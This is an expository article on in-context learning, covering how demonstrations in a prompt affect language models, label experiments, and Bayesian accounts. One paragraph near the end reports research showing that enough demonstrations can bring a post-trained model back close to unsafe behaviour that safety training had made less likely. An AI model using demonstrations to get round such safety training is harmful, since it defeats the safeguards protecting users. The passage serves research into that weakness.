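# How examples in a prompt shape a language model's behaviour and bring out latent capabilities

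## What is a demonstration, and what can it change?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It works in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Given "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A simple program then draws one of them, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training sets the weights, the numbers inside the network that these probabilities depend on. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but a user can still change the prompt, which is the text that goes in.

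Users often put worked examples, called demonstrations, in a prompt. Each demonstration is an input followed by the output the user wants for it. After a few demonstrations, a model often performs a task that it would otherwise fail, or answers in a different style. Researchers call the improvement in-context learning. "Learning" is a slightly strong word for it, since the model's weights do not change and a later prompt without the demonstrations gets no benefit from them. The effect is also surprising because, as a post from the Stanford AI Lab observes, developers train these models to predict the next token, not to learn from lists of examples. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of language models by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), still lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to fit into a single framework.

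### A prompt with and without demonstrations

Sentiment classification, the task of telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, makes a convenient illustration. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models snippets of film reviews and replaced the answer "negative sentiment" with the nonsense word "foo" and "positive sentiment" with "bar". Their standard prompt held 16 demonstrations of each kind. Cut down to two of each, it looks like this:

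```
Input: a pale imitation
Output: foo

Input: with purpose and finesse
Output: bar

Input: falls flat as a spoof
Output: foo

Input: the work of a genuine and singular artist
Output: bar

Input: is a light, fun cheese puff of a movie
Output:
```

The version without demonstrations keeps only the last item:

```
Input: is a light, fun cheese puff of a movie
Output:
```

Both prompts stop after "Output:", so the next token is the answer. In the longer prompt, a capable model should put most of its probability on "bar". The shorter prompt contains neither word, so a model has no reason to prefer "bar" to "foo" or to any other continuation. It might produce "positive", a plot summary or another review. A prompt without demonstrations therefore usually includes an instruction, which here could be to answer "foo" for a bad review and "bar" for a good one. How much demonstrations seem to help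 depends partly on how good the instruction was in the prompt without them.

Experimenters often compare the probabilities of the permitted answers directly, without sampling a token, and count the most probable as the model's choice. They mostly use log-probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities and are measured in nats. Suppose the model gives "bar" a probability of 0.66 and "foo" 0.09, with the rest spread over other tokens. The log-probabilities are about −0.42 and −2.41, so "bar" leads by about 2 nats, which means it is about seven times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4). A lead of 4 nats would mean about 55 times as likely, and a lead of 0 is a tie.

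Logarithms are useful when an answer has several tokens. The probability of a sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Log probabilities also show changes that accuracy misses. For example, an extra demonstration could increase the lead of "bar" from 0.5 to 2 nats without changing the answer.

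### Prompts, models and labels

A zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, a few-shot prompt contains a handful, and a many-shot prompt contains dozens to thousands. The upper limit depends on the context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

The historical starting point is *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Its context window of 2,048 tokens had room for 10 to 100 demonstrations, and the paper called any number in that range few-shot. For each test question, the researchers drew demonstrations at random from the task's training set, without changing the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. On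 WebQuestions, a similar set, the figures were 14.4%, 25.3% and 41.5%. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did, which suggested that larger models make better use of what the prompt contains. But on some tasks demonstrations helped little. On one test of whether a sentence implies another, GPT-3 did little better than chance even with demonstrations.

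GPT-3 in that paper was a base model, which is trained only to predict text. A post-trained model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions, suit human preferences or reason at length. A base model continues a document, so it may follow a lone question with more questions, whereas a post-trained model is likely to treat the question as a request. Demonstrations add less where an instruction is already enough. Most models the public uses today are post-trained, so a result from a 2020 base model needs checking before it is applied to them.

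In a classification task, the output part of a demonstration is its label. Golden labels are the correct ones. Random labels are drawn by chance from the permitted set, and *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) compared them with golden labels. Flipped labels are systematically swapped, so that every good review is labelled bad and every bad review is labelled good. Of the three kinds, only flipped labels follow a consistent rule that contradicts the truth. With two labels, a coin toss for each demonstration leaves half of them correct on average, so Wei and colleagues treat flipping half the labels as the same thing as randomising them.

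The effect of a flip also depends on the label words. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt above gives an equally good prompt with a different naming convention, because nothing ties "foo" to bad films. Swapping "negative" and "positive" makes the demonstrations conflict with what the words mean everywhere else in the training text. Brown and colleagues deliberately used the meanings of label words by naming the two options "True" and "False" rather than 0 and 1. Researchers who want labels without such meanings have to be careful, since even an apparently blank symbol can carry an association. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found that "0" tends to be associated with the negative class, so they drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt.

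### The same examples as training data

Labelled examples can also be used for fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training the model on them and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the wanted outputs more probable. Brown and colleagues report that this typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. When the reviews labelled foo and bar serve as demonstrations, they have to appear in every prompt in which the user wants these labels. After fine-tuning on enough such reviews, the short prompt with a single review would probably be enough to produce "bar", and the change would persist for every later user of that copy of the model. Fine-tuning might also alter the model's answers to prompts that have nothing to do with films.

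The same set of labels can work well in a prompt and poorly in fine-tuning, or the reverse. Fine-tuning processes examples in batches and can average out scattered errors across thousands of them, while a prompt presents a small number all at once, next to the question. This difference matters for Internal Coherence Maximization, an algorithm that searches for a consistent set of labels without using human labels, because its output can serve as either demonstrations or training data. Only the scores obtained by prompting are direct evidence about demonstrations.

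GPT-3's results do not show whether examples work better in a prompt or as fine-tuning data. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2% in the few-shot setting, compared with 60.5% for T5-11B+SSM, a smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions from memory. On WebQuestions, GPT-3 scored 41.5% and T5-11B+SSM scored 44.7%. Because the two models also differed in size and training, a fair comparison would test both uses with the same model and the same examples. Brown and colleagues left the fine-tuning of GPT-3 to later work.

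### How information moves from one example to the next

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer maintains a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Δ(attention) + Δ(feed-forward), where h is the vector and the Δ terms are the contributions of the layer's two parts. In GPT-3, the vector has 12,288 entries and there are 96 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each vocabulary token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The lead of "bar" over "foo" in nats equals the difference between their scores. Because the vector is a sum,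 researchers can estimate how much a given part of the network raised or lowered that lead, if they account for a rescaling step before the scores.

The feed-forward part of a layer works on each position separately, while attention heads carry information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes which earlier positions a head takes information from and what it copies from them into the stream at the current position. In the review prompt, a head at the final "Output:" could, hypothetically, take information from the positions where "bar" appears and add something that raises the score of "bar". GPT-3 has 96 heads in every layer, more than 9,000 in total, and it takes experiments to find out which of them matter for a given prompt.

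### Latent capabilities, and three possible effects

A latent capability is an ability that the weights already support but that a plain prompt does not bring out. Elicitation is getting the model to show it. The zero-shot score alone cannot establish that a capability is latent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that in fine-tuning, a latent ability and a missing one can start from the same zero-shot performance and both can improve as examples accumulate, though the latent one may need very little data to appear. Similarly, when demonstrations in a prompt raise a score from 14% to 41%, they may have elicited a latent ability or supplied a missing one.

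They may do so in at least three ways. One is to identify a task the model already knows. TriviaQA is a fairly clear case, because the demonstrations are other questions with other answers and could hardly have taught GPT-3 the facts it needed. Those facts were already in the weights, so the seven extra points must have come from something else, such as a clearer indication of what kind of answer to give. Brown and colleagues suggested something similar for WebQuestions, where the questions or the answer style may have been unlike the text GPT-3 was trained on.

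Demonstrations might also teach a model a new task by supplying a rule it did not have. GPT-3 could unscramble words and use an invented verb, "screeg", in a sentence, and Brown and colleagues thought such synthetic tasks were the most likely to be learned from scratch. The verb was new, but using a defined word in a sentence was already a familiar task. It is similarly unclear whether a model learns a new task when reviews are labelled "foo" and "bar". Training text probably never paired "foo" with bad reviews, so the pairing has to come from the prompt. Yet *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) argues that the model may simply judge the sentiment, as it already could, and use the prompt only to look up which label went with similar reviews. Brown and colleagues described a spectrum from recognising a familiar task in a different format to learning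 an entirely new skill, and expected GPT-3's place on it to vary from task to task.

Finally, demonstrations may set style and conduct: how long an answer is, what form it takes, and whether the model complies or declines. If a prompt contains three questions with one-line answers and the model answers the next question in one line, it has not become more knowledgeable. But format can change a test score considerably. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. A sensible continuation may still be wrong, because nothing in the text indicates that exactly one word should follow. Brown and colleagues recast the passages as sentences with a blank to fill, and GPT-3's score rose from 76.2% zero-shot to 86.4% few-shot. With only one demonstration it fell to 72.5%, perhaps because a single example was too little to make the pattern recognisable. The zero-shot prompts did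 not use the blanks, so some of the gain may come from the new layout.

A single prompt can have all of these effects at once. The four labelled reviews indicate that the task concerns sentiment, supply the names foo and bar, and limit the answer to one word. But each effect should respond differently when an experimenter changes the prompt. If demonstrations only identify a known task, wrong labels should do modest harm if the task is still recognisable, and additional examples should soon stop helping. If they teach a rule, the model has to learn it from how inputs are paired with labels, so more pairs should help for longer. If they set a style, the form of the outputs should matter more than whether they are correct. Pan and colleagues call the first two abilities task recognition and task learning, and changing the labels is the most direct way to distinguish them.

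## Which parts of a demonstration does the model use?

Min and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on this question in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They put 16 demonstrations in each prompt and replaced every correct label with a random one. This lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. The small drop was unexpected, because a classifier trained from scratch on randomly labelled reviews could not learn which ones are favourable.

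The paper's 12 models were six networks, each used in two ways. In the direct method, the label follows the input, as in the film-review prompts, and the experimenter picks the label y with the highest P(y | x), where x is the input. In the channel method, the label comes first, and the experimenter picks the label that makes the text of the input most probable, which is the one with the highest P(x | y). The networks ranged from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to GPT-3. All were base models from 2019 to 2021 except MetaICL, a copy of GPT-2 Large that its developers had trained further on tasks laid out as demonstrations. MetaICL lost less than 1 point when the labels were random.

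Performance fell surprisingly little further when all the labels were wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of its improvement from demonstrations on classification tasks and 100% on multiple choice. GPT-J, a network with 6 billion weights, kept 97% on multiple choice. It lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

### Inputs, label words and format

Min and colleagues then altered the other parts of the demonstrations. The table shows each change applied to a film review. The unrelated sentence and the random word are invented for illustration.

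| What changes | Demonstration | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (golden label) | falls flat as a spoof → negative | |
| Random label | falls flat as a spoof → positive | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random label, unrelated input | the ferry leaves at noon → positive | usually a further 3 to 16 points lower |
| Random English word as label | falls flat as a spoof → harbour | a further 5 to 16 points lower (direct); little change (channel) |
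| No label | falls flat as a spoof | close to the score without demonstrations, or below it |

The unrelated sentences came from a general collection of text. Min and colleagues suggest they did so much harm because a network trained to continue text works best when the earlier text resembles what follows. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J with the direct method did worse with unrelated inputs than with no demonstrations. The choice of label words mattered mainly for the direct method, in which the network has to give the right label a high probability. In the channel method, the network reads the label but doesn't have to produce it, so an odd word does little harm.

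Pairing an input with an output helped even when half of each pair was useless. With the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of its improvement from demonstrations on classification tasks when they were random sentences with randomly assigned labels. A bare list of labels did significantly worse. A likely reason is that a run of complete pairs makes another complete pair the most probable continuation, so the model fills in the missing label.

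Scores rose little beyond eight demonstrations, whether the labels were correct or random, which suggests task recognition. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels. They also noted that anyone with unlabelled reviews can attach random labels and score nearly as well as with correct ones, so an ordinary zero-shot score understates what the model can do. A method for producing labels, such as Internal Coherence Maximization, therefore has to beat random labels before any improvement can be attributed to the labels it produces.

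### Where correct labels matter

An average over 26 datasets can hide large differences between them. Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, found a hate-speech dataset on which GPT-J scored about 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with golden ones. To measure such effects, they varied the percentage s of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the accuracy y:

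y = β₀ + β₁s

They call the slope β₁ the sensitivity. Over 17 classification datasets it was 0.309, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. Half of random labels on a two-way task are wrong, so the line implies a loss of about 15 points, several times what Min and colleagues had reported. The slope for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

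A steep slope means more on a task where demonstrations help a lot, so Yoo and colleagues also divided the advantage of golden labels over random ones by the advantage of golden labels over no demonstrations. If a model scores 50% without demonstrations, 65% with random labels and 80% with golden ones, this ratio is (80 − 65)/(80 − 50) = 0.5, meaning that half of the benefit depends on the labels being right.

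For their main comparison, Yoo and colleagues used the direct method and plain accuracy, while Min and colleagues used both the direct and channel methods and scored classification by macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The channel method was less sensitive to wrong labels. Sensitivity was also lower when the prompt described the task in detail, presumably because the model then depends less on the demonstrations to work out what to do. Sensitivity rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 1 to 16.

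Wrong labels may also appear to do little harm because a model that is already guessing has little accuracy to lose. On the datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1, the models could barely do the task even with golden labels. Min and colleagues mention in a footnote that several of their models, used directly, were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets, so some of the small losses they found may be weak evidence that labels don't matter.

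The high figures partly reflect how often each label appears in the prompt. In a dataset where most posts are harmless, replacing correct labels with wrong ones also changes these frequencies, which alone can push a model towards the wrong answer. Yoo and colleagues checked this by using equal numbers of each label on the imbalanced datasets. The sensitivity fell but was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, and 0.308 for GPT-J, so much of the remaining effect comes from how inputs are paired with labels.

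Accuracy also does not capture all changes in confidence. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the log-probability of the correct label on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most the context window could hold. Random labels lowered this log-probability on all nine tasks for LLaMa-2-70B, Meta's base model. It fell by 0.51 nats on film reviews, 0.80 on sorting news stories by topic, and only 0.04 on a paraphrase task. A drop of 0.51 nats reduces the typical probability of the correct label to about 60% of its previous value, and a drop of 0.80 reduces it to about 45%.

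Random labels often affected accuracy much less than log-probabilities. On film reviews, for example, the log-probabilities got worse for all four Falcon models, but only one model lost a sizeable amount of accuracy. The damage also grew as the prompt got longer, so a test with 16 demonstrations shows only the early part of it. Kossen and colleagues add that only one model in the 2022 study had more than 20 billion weights, and that in their own tests larger models reacted more strongly to random labels.

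### Recognising a task and learning one

Random labels destroy the information in the pairing but leave familiar words such as "negative" and "positive" in the prompt. Pan and colleagues added the opposite condition, in which the pairing is consistent but the labels are numbers, letters or symbols with no connection to the task. They also took out any wording that described the task. A model that does well with random labels must have recognised the task, whereas a model can do well with abstract labels only by using the pairing. They define pure task recognition by an equation:

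p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

On the left, the prediction for a new input x depends on how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. On the right, it depends only on which inputs and labels appear, so shuffling the labels among the inputs would not change it.

Pan and colleagues ran both conditions on 16 classification datasets with three families of base models. With random labels, even the smallest models beat guessing. Given eight demonstrations, the 350-million-weight GPT-3 beat it by about 10 points, and a model of the same size from Meta's OPT family beat it by about 5. These scores stayed roughly flat as the models grew to as many as 175 billion weights and the prompts to 32 demonstrations.

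With abstract labels, by contrast, small networks did poorly however many demonstrations they had, while large ones kept improving with more. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well with abstract labels as with golden ones. LLaMA-65B also improved but did not catch up. Performance rose more steeply for sentiment than for judging whether one sentence implies another, which is harder to learn from arbitrary symbols.

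This largely reconciles the earlier results. Min and colleagues mostly tested networks of up to 13 billion weights with 16 demonstrations, and in that range task recognition accounts for most of the benefit from demonstrations. With larger networks and longer prompts, correct labels outperform random ones because the models also use the pairing between inputs and labels.

Task recognition could improve with model size even though the score with random labels stays flat. Random labels contain noise as well as hints about the task, and a model that is better at using the pairing of inputs and labels may also be better at following the noise. Kossen and colleagues raise the related possibility that a capable model might detect that the labels are random and imitate the randomness. Pan and colleagues also concede that success with abstract labels may be an advanced form of task recognition, in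 which the model maps the pattern back to a concept it already has.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the demonstrations but not in the answer key, so a model that follows the demonstrations scores below 50% on a two-way task. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance, so the flipped labels could cancel their usual answers but not reverse them. In every model family, the smaller models changed their answers little.

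OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, so the best evidence about the effect of size comes from Google's PaLM models, which differed only in their number of weights (8, 62 or 540 billion). With flipped labels, these models' accuracy fell as low as 31%.

When Wei and colleagues replaced the usual labels with "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost a good deal more. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the two smaller PaLM models scored close to chance and the largest scored well above it. In another test, the inputs had no familiar meaning either. Each was a list of 16 whole numbers, labelled according to whether a hidden linear formula put it above or below a threshold. The largest model in OpenAI's Codex family beat chance by 19 points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. With only 100 test items, one standard error is about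 5 points, so the largest model's result is solid evidence but a 9-point margin is doubtful.

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after further training on tasks phrased as instructions. With foo and bar as labels, the 8-billion-weight version beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points, so this post-training had made it better at using the pairing of inputs and labels. But no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance when the labels were flipped, so the ordinary meanings of the label words had become harder to override. Other kinds of post-training may not have this second effect, since text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions and it reversed most of its answers when the labels were flipped.

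Kossen and colleagues dispute both parts of the claim that large models override what they learned in training and small ones do not. In their tests, models with as few as 7 billion parameters could shift their predictions towards the flipped labels. Large models predicted the flipped labels better than chance but remained less certain than they were with the correct labels, and this gap had levelled off by the time the context window was full. An instruction explaining the flip helped only at first.

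The disagreement about large models is partly about the measure, since a model can reverse most of its answers while still giving the old ones a fair amount of probability. "Override" is then a reasonable description of the change in answers but overstates the change in probabilities. The disagreement about small models is more substantial, and the two teams used different models and different numbers of demonstrations.

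### Order, wording and newer models

Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the order of demonstrations matters. They used equal numbers of golden and flipped labels and arranged them in three ways: golden first, flipped first, or alternating. The models' predictions changed with the order, leaning towards whichever rule came last. A learner that weighed all the evidence equally would have made the same predictions each time.

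Order may matter less when the demonstrations agree. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four post-trained models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. Shuffling the same demonstrations changed average accuracy only slightly, and the best kind of prompt stayed the best. The two findings are compatible, because when every example follows one rule, the last few show the same rule as the first few. Some orderings could still do much worse than the average, particularly in a short prompt. The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) still lists format, order and the choice of examples among the things that can change a model's output dramatically. *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026) gives positional bias as one reason why adding examples does not guarantee an improvement.

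De Wynter tested the effect of wording by replacing the instruction at the top of the prompt with random words. Averaged over tasks and numbers of demonstrations, GPT-4 Turbo scored 57% with the real instruction and 32% with the random one. The gap shrank as demonstrations were added, up to a maximum of 100, and the prompts with random instructions came to score nearly as well as the normal ones, or equally well. De Wynter suggests that this happens because the instruction is a single piece of evidence, so its share of the total falls with each added demonstration. When the words inside the demonstrations were also random, the average score was 23%.

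These experiments tried to prevent the models from relying on what they already knew by using nine artificial tasks, such as finding the string "abcabb" in a longer string or deciding whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations, whereas scores in 2022 had levelled off at eight. This fits the distinction between recognising a familiar task and learning a new one.

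Part of the improvement from adding demonstrations can come from learning the answer format rather than the task's rule. On one maze task, prompts made up only of demonstrations scored 9% with two examples and 77% with a hundred. Guessing yes or no would score about 50%, so a score of 9% means most answers were not in a form the grading program could read.

The models also learned some tasks much better than others. They averaged 94% on finding the string, close to the 95% ceiling that de Wynter had set by mislabelling one item in twenty, but reached 63% on solving a maze and 61% on recognising a reversed string. Accuracy fell as the test items became less like the demonstrations. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust kind. Niu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning goes beyond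 memorised training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

None of this repeats the 2022 experiment on newer models. De Wynter tested random labels, but randomised the answer key along with the demonstrations, so the results cannot show how well a model identifies the true task despite bad labels. The four models date from 2023 and 2024. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and expected them to do better on these tasks but remain brittle. It is still unknown how much random labels would reduce the performance of a leading model of 2026.

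### A task the model could not have known

Identifying who wrote a private message is the clearest case of a task that needs its labels. Kossen and colleagues (2023) tested models on messages that two of them had sent each other. The messages had never been public, so no training text could have linked these writing styles to these two people. Accuracy still rose as demonstrations were added, and larger LLaMa-2 models did better than smaller ones. Only Falcon-7B-Instruct failed to beat guessing. A model may well have learned in training what identifying an author means in general, but it could only learn which style belonged to whom from the pairing of messages with names in the prompt, and random names would have removed that information.

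The film reviews are different, because the labels "negative" and "positive" already indicate sentiment, and the model can judge sentiment from what it learned in training. The random-label results prove that a model can identify a familiar task like this without correct labels, but not that it can learn a new task without them, since the models had little left to learn in the tasks tested. *Context-Adaptive Inference* repeats the claim that the distribution of the inputs often matters more than correct labels. That may be true for film reviews, but to tell two strangers' messages apart, a model needs some of them labelled with the correct author.

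## Does the model infer a known task, or run a learning algorithm?

Two theories try to explain how a network with fixed weights can recognise a familiar task despite random labels and also learn an unfamiliar one from correct labels. In the first, the model uses the demonstrations as evidence about which of many familiar tasks the text belongs to, and weighs that evidence according to Bayes' rule. In the second, the network's layers run a learning procedure on the demonstrations while processing the prompt, much as a developer would during fine-tuning. The theories correspond roughly to task recognition and task learning, but in some settings they give exactly the same predictions.

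### Demonstrations as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

Their explanation lies in the training text. The sentences of a biography belong together, and a network predicts them better if it works out early that the text is a biography, in which a nationality tends to follow a name and an occupation tends to come next. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that holds a document together a latent concept. Demonstrations of one task share a concept too, so a network that has learned to infer concepts from documents can also infer the task from a prompt. Its prediction is then an average over all the concepts it knows:

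p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor is the prediction the model would make if it were certain of the concept. The second is the weight on that prediction, which is the posterior, the probability of the concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(prompt | concept) × p(concept), where p(concept) is the prior, the probability of the concept before the model processes any demonstrations.

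Suppose there are only two concepts, one in which film reviews have their ordinary labels and one in which the labels are reversed. The reversed rule has a prior probability of 1%, so its prior odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that 80% of labels follow whichever rule applies. A reversed label then has a probability of 0.8 under the reversed rule and 0.2 under the ordinary one. Each demonstration with a reversed label therefore multiplies the odds of the reversed rule by 4, and each one with an ordinary label divides them by 4.

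| Demonstrations | Odds on the reversed rule | Probability of the reversed rule | Probability that the next label is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% | 21% |
| 2 agreeing | 16 to 99 | 14% | 28% |
| 3 agreeing | 64 to 99 | 39% | 44% |
| 4 agreeing | 256 to 99 | 72% | 63% |
| 3 agreeing, 1 opposed | 16 to 99 | 14% | 28% |
| 6 agreeing | 4,096 to 99 | 98% | 79% |

The last column is the average from the formula. With four agreeing demonstrations, it is 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.2, or about 0.63. Changing one of the four to an opposed demonstration divides the odds of the rule by 16, because the prompt loses one piece of evidence for the rule and gains one against it. The probability of the rule falls from about 72% to about 14%, the same as with only two agreeing demonstrations. Evidence can also have little visible effect at first. The first two demonstrations add 13 percentage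 points to the probability of the rule, and the next two add 58.

Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the posterior settles on the right concept as the number of demonstrations grows, and the model's error rate then becomes as low as possible. For each wrong concept, they define r as the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration of that concept to the right one. After n demonstrations, the wrong concept's weight relative to the right one is proportional to exp(n × r), which shrinks to zero if r tends to a negative number. In the example with only agreeing demonstrations, r is −ln 4, so the ordinary rule loses three quarters of its relative weight with each demonstration.

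The assumptions are strong. Each concept must generate text by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and produces a token from each. The network must reproduce the statistics of its training text perfectly, and the right concept must be one of those that generated that text. The demonstrations must also distinguish the concepts clearly enough to outweigh the noise from joining unrelated examples. A biography would rarely continue from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins in the prompt are improbable text. If the concepts are too similar to meet this condition, the expected error still falls as each demonstration gets longer, so both the inputs and the labels contain useful information.

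To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on GINC, a set of artificial documents with such concepts built in. The networks learned from demonstrations, and did better with longer or more numerous ones. The documents' concept structure was crucial to this ability. Some of the networks were LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. Their learning from demonstrations was qualitatively similar to that of transformers, so the ability does not seem to require a transformer's attention heads.

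The theory fits the random-label results well because random labels remove only one of several sources of evidence about the concept, as Stanford AI Lab's post points out. The post also cites Razeghi and colleagues, who found that GPT-J did better at arithmetic from demonstrations when the numbers and units in a question had been common in its training text. That correlation is evidence that training plays a role, but frequent terms would help under many theories.

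The theory explains unfamiliar tasks less well. The post describes an artificial task in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, which was probably not the concept behind any training document. One reply is that a concept may combine several parts, so a model that has learned about categories and about swapping labels separately could give some prior probability to a combination it has never encountered. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, since almost any success could count as a new combination of old parts.

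### Do the learning curves look Bayesian?

If a model weighs evidence by Bayes' rule, the number of demonstrations should determine how fast it improves. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this into a curve for the expected probability of the next correct output after n demonstrations:

p(n) = [ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn)]

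Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the priors of the demonstrated task and its rivals, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the task and its rivals give to a correct demonstration. K measures how much evidence the model takes from each demonstration. With ρ₁ = 0.01, P₁ = 0.8, P₂ = 0.2 and K = 1, four demonstrations give the same 63% as in the table.

Arora and colleagues first fitted the Bayesian curve to small transformers that they had trained on GINC documents. The true priors were equal for all five hidden processes, and the fitted priors were roughly equal too. They then fitted the curve to the first 5% of the points and used it to predict the rest. Its average error, relative to the mean probability, was 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for a power law, 8.1% for a logistic curve and 11.4% for a power law with an extra parameter. When they fitted all the points at once, the logistic curve did slightly better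 than the Bayesian one.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. For seven post-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights, all four curves had average errors between 16.0% and 16.8%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The logistic curve again had the lowest error. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it, since curves with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

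The parameters of the Bayesian curve are interpretable. Arora and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The fitted prior for unsafe behaviour was lower in the post-trained model, but the posterior still rose close to its maximum with enough demonstrations. On this reading, post-training made the behaviour less likely at the start without removing the model's ability to produce it. The curve can therefore help distinguish a low prior from a missing ability, even if the model's internal procedure is not literally Bayesian.

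### A test that does not depend on fitting a curve

Because several curves can fit the same data, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a property that a Bayesian learner must have. If the order of the observations carries no information, the learner's prediction should not change on average when it adds its own guesses to the data:

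p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Z₁ to Zₙ are the observations so far, and k is any positive whole number. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. In the film-review example, the learner gives a 63% probability to a reversed label after four agreeing demonstrations. Suppose it samples a label from its own prediction and adds that label to the prompt as a fifth demonstration. If the label is reversed, which happens with probability 63%, the prediction rises to 75%. Otherwise it falls to 44%. The average of these two predictions, weighted by their probabilities, is still 63%, as it should be, because the learner has obtained no new information about the world.

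Falck and colleagues illustrate why the martingale property matters in practice with the example of a medical trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the other 50. If the model lacks this property, its forecast for a given patient can depend on whether it fills in that patient's result first or last, even though the order of the patients is arbitrary.

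They tested two sizes of GPT-3 along with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but used GPT-4 in only some experiments. In the simplest experiment, a model received 50 flips of a simulated coin and continued the sequence. Most models passed when the continuation had 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they failed more often with 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short text records of patients with a symptom and a disease.

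Falck and colleagues also tested how quickly a model's uncertainty shrinks as it sees more data. Uncertainty shrank more slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than it would in a Bayesian learner, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident with few observations. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin flips than the largest GPT-3, which Falck and colleagues suggest may be because they were trained to follow instructions.

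They conclude that their results falsify the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian. This conclusion is convincing for the simple version of the claim, in which the model treats demonstrations as interchangeable draws from one task. It also agrees with Kossen and colleagues' finding that predictions depend more on the demonstrations at the end of the prompt. However, a Bayesian learner's predictions could depend on order if it assumed that order carries information. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the training distribution makes neighbouring examples dependent on each other, and their GINC networks were also sensitive to order.

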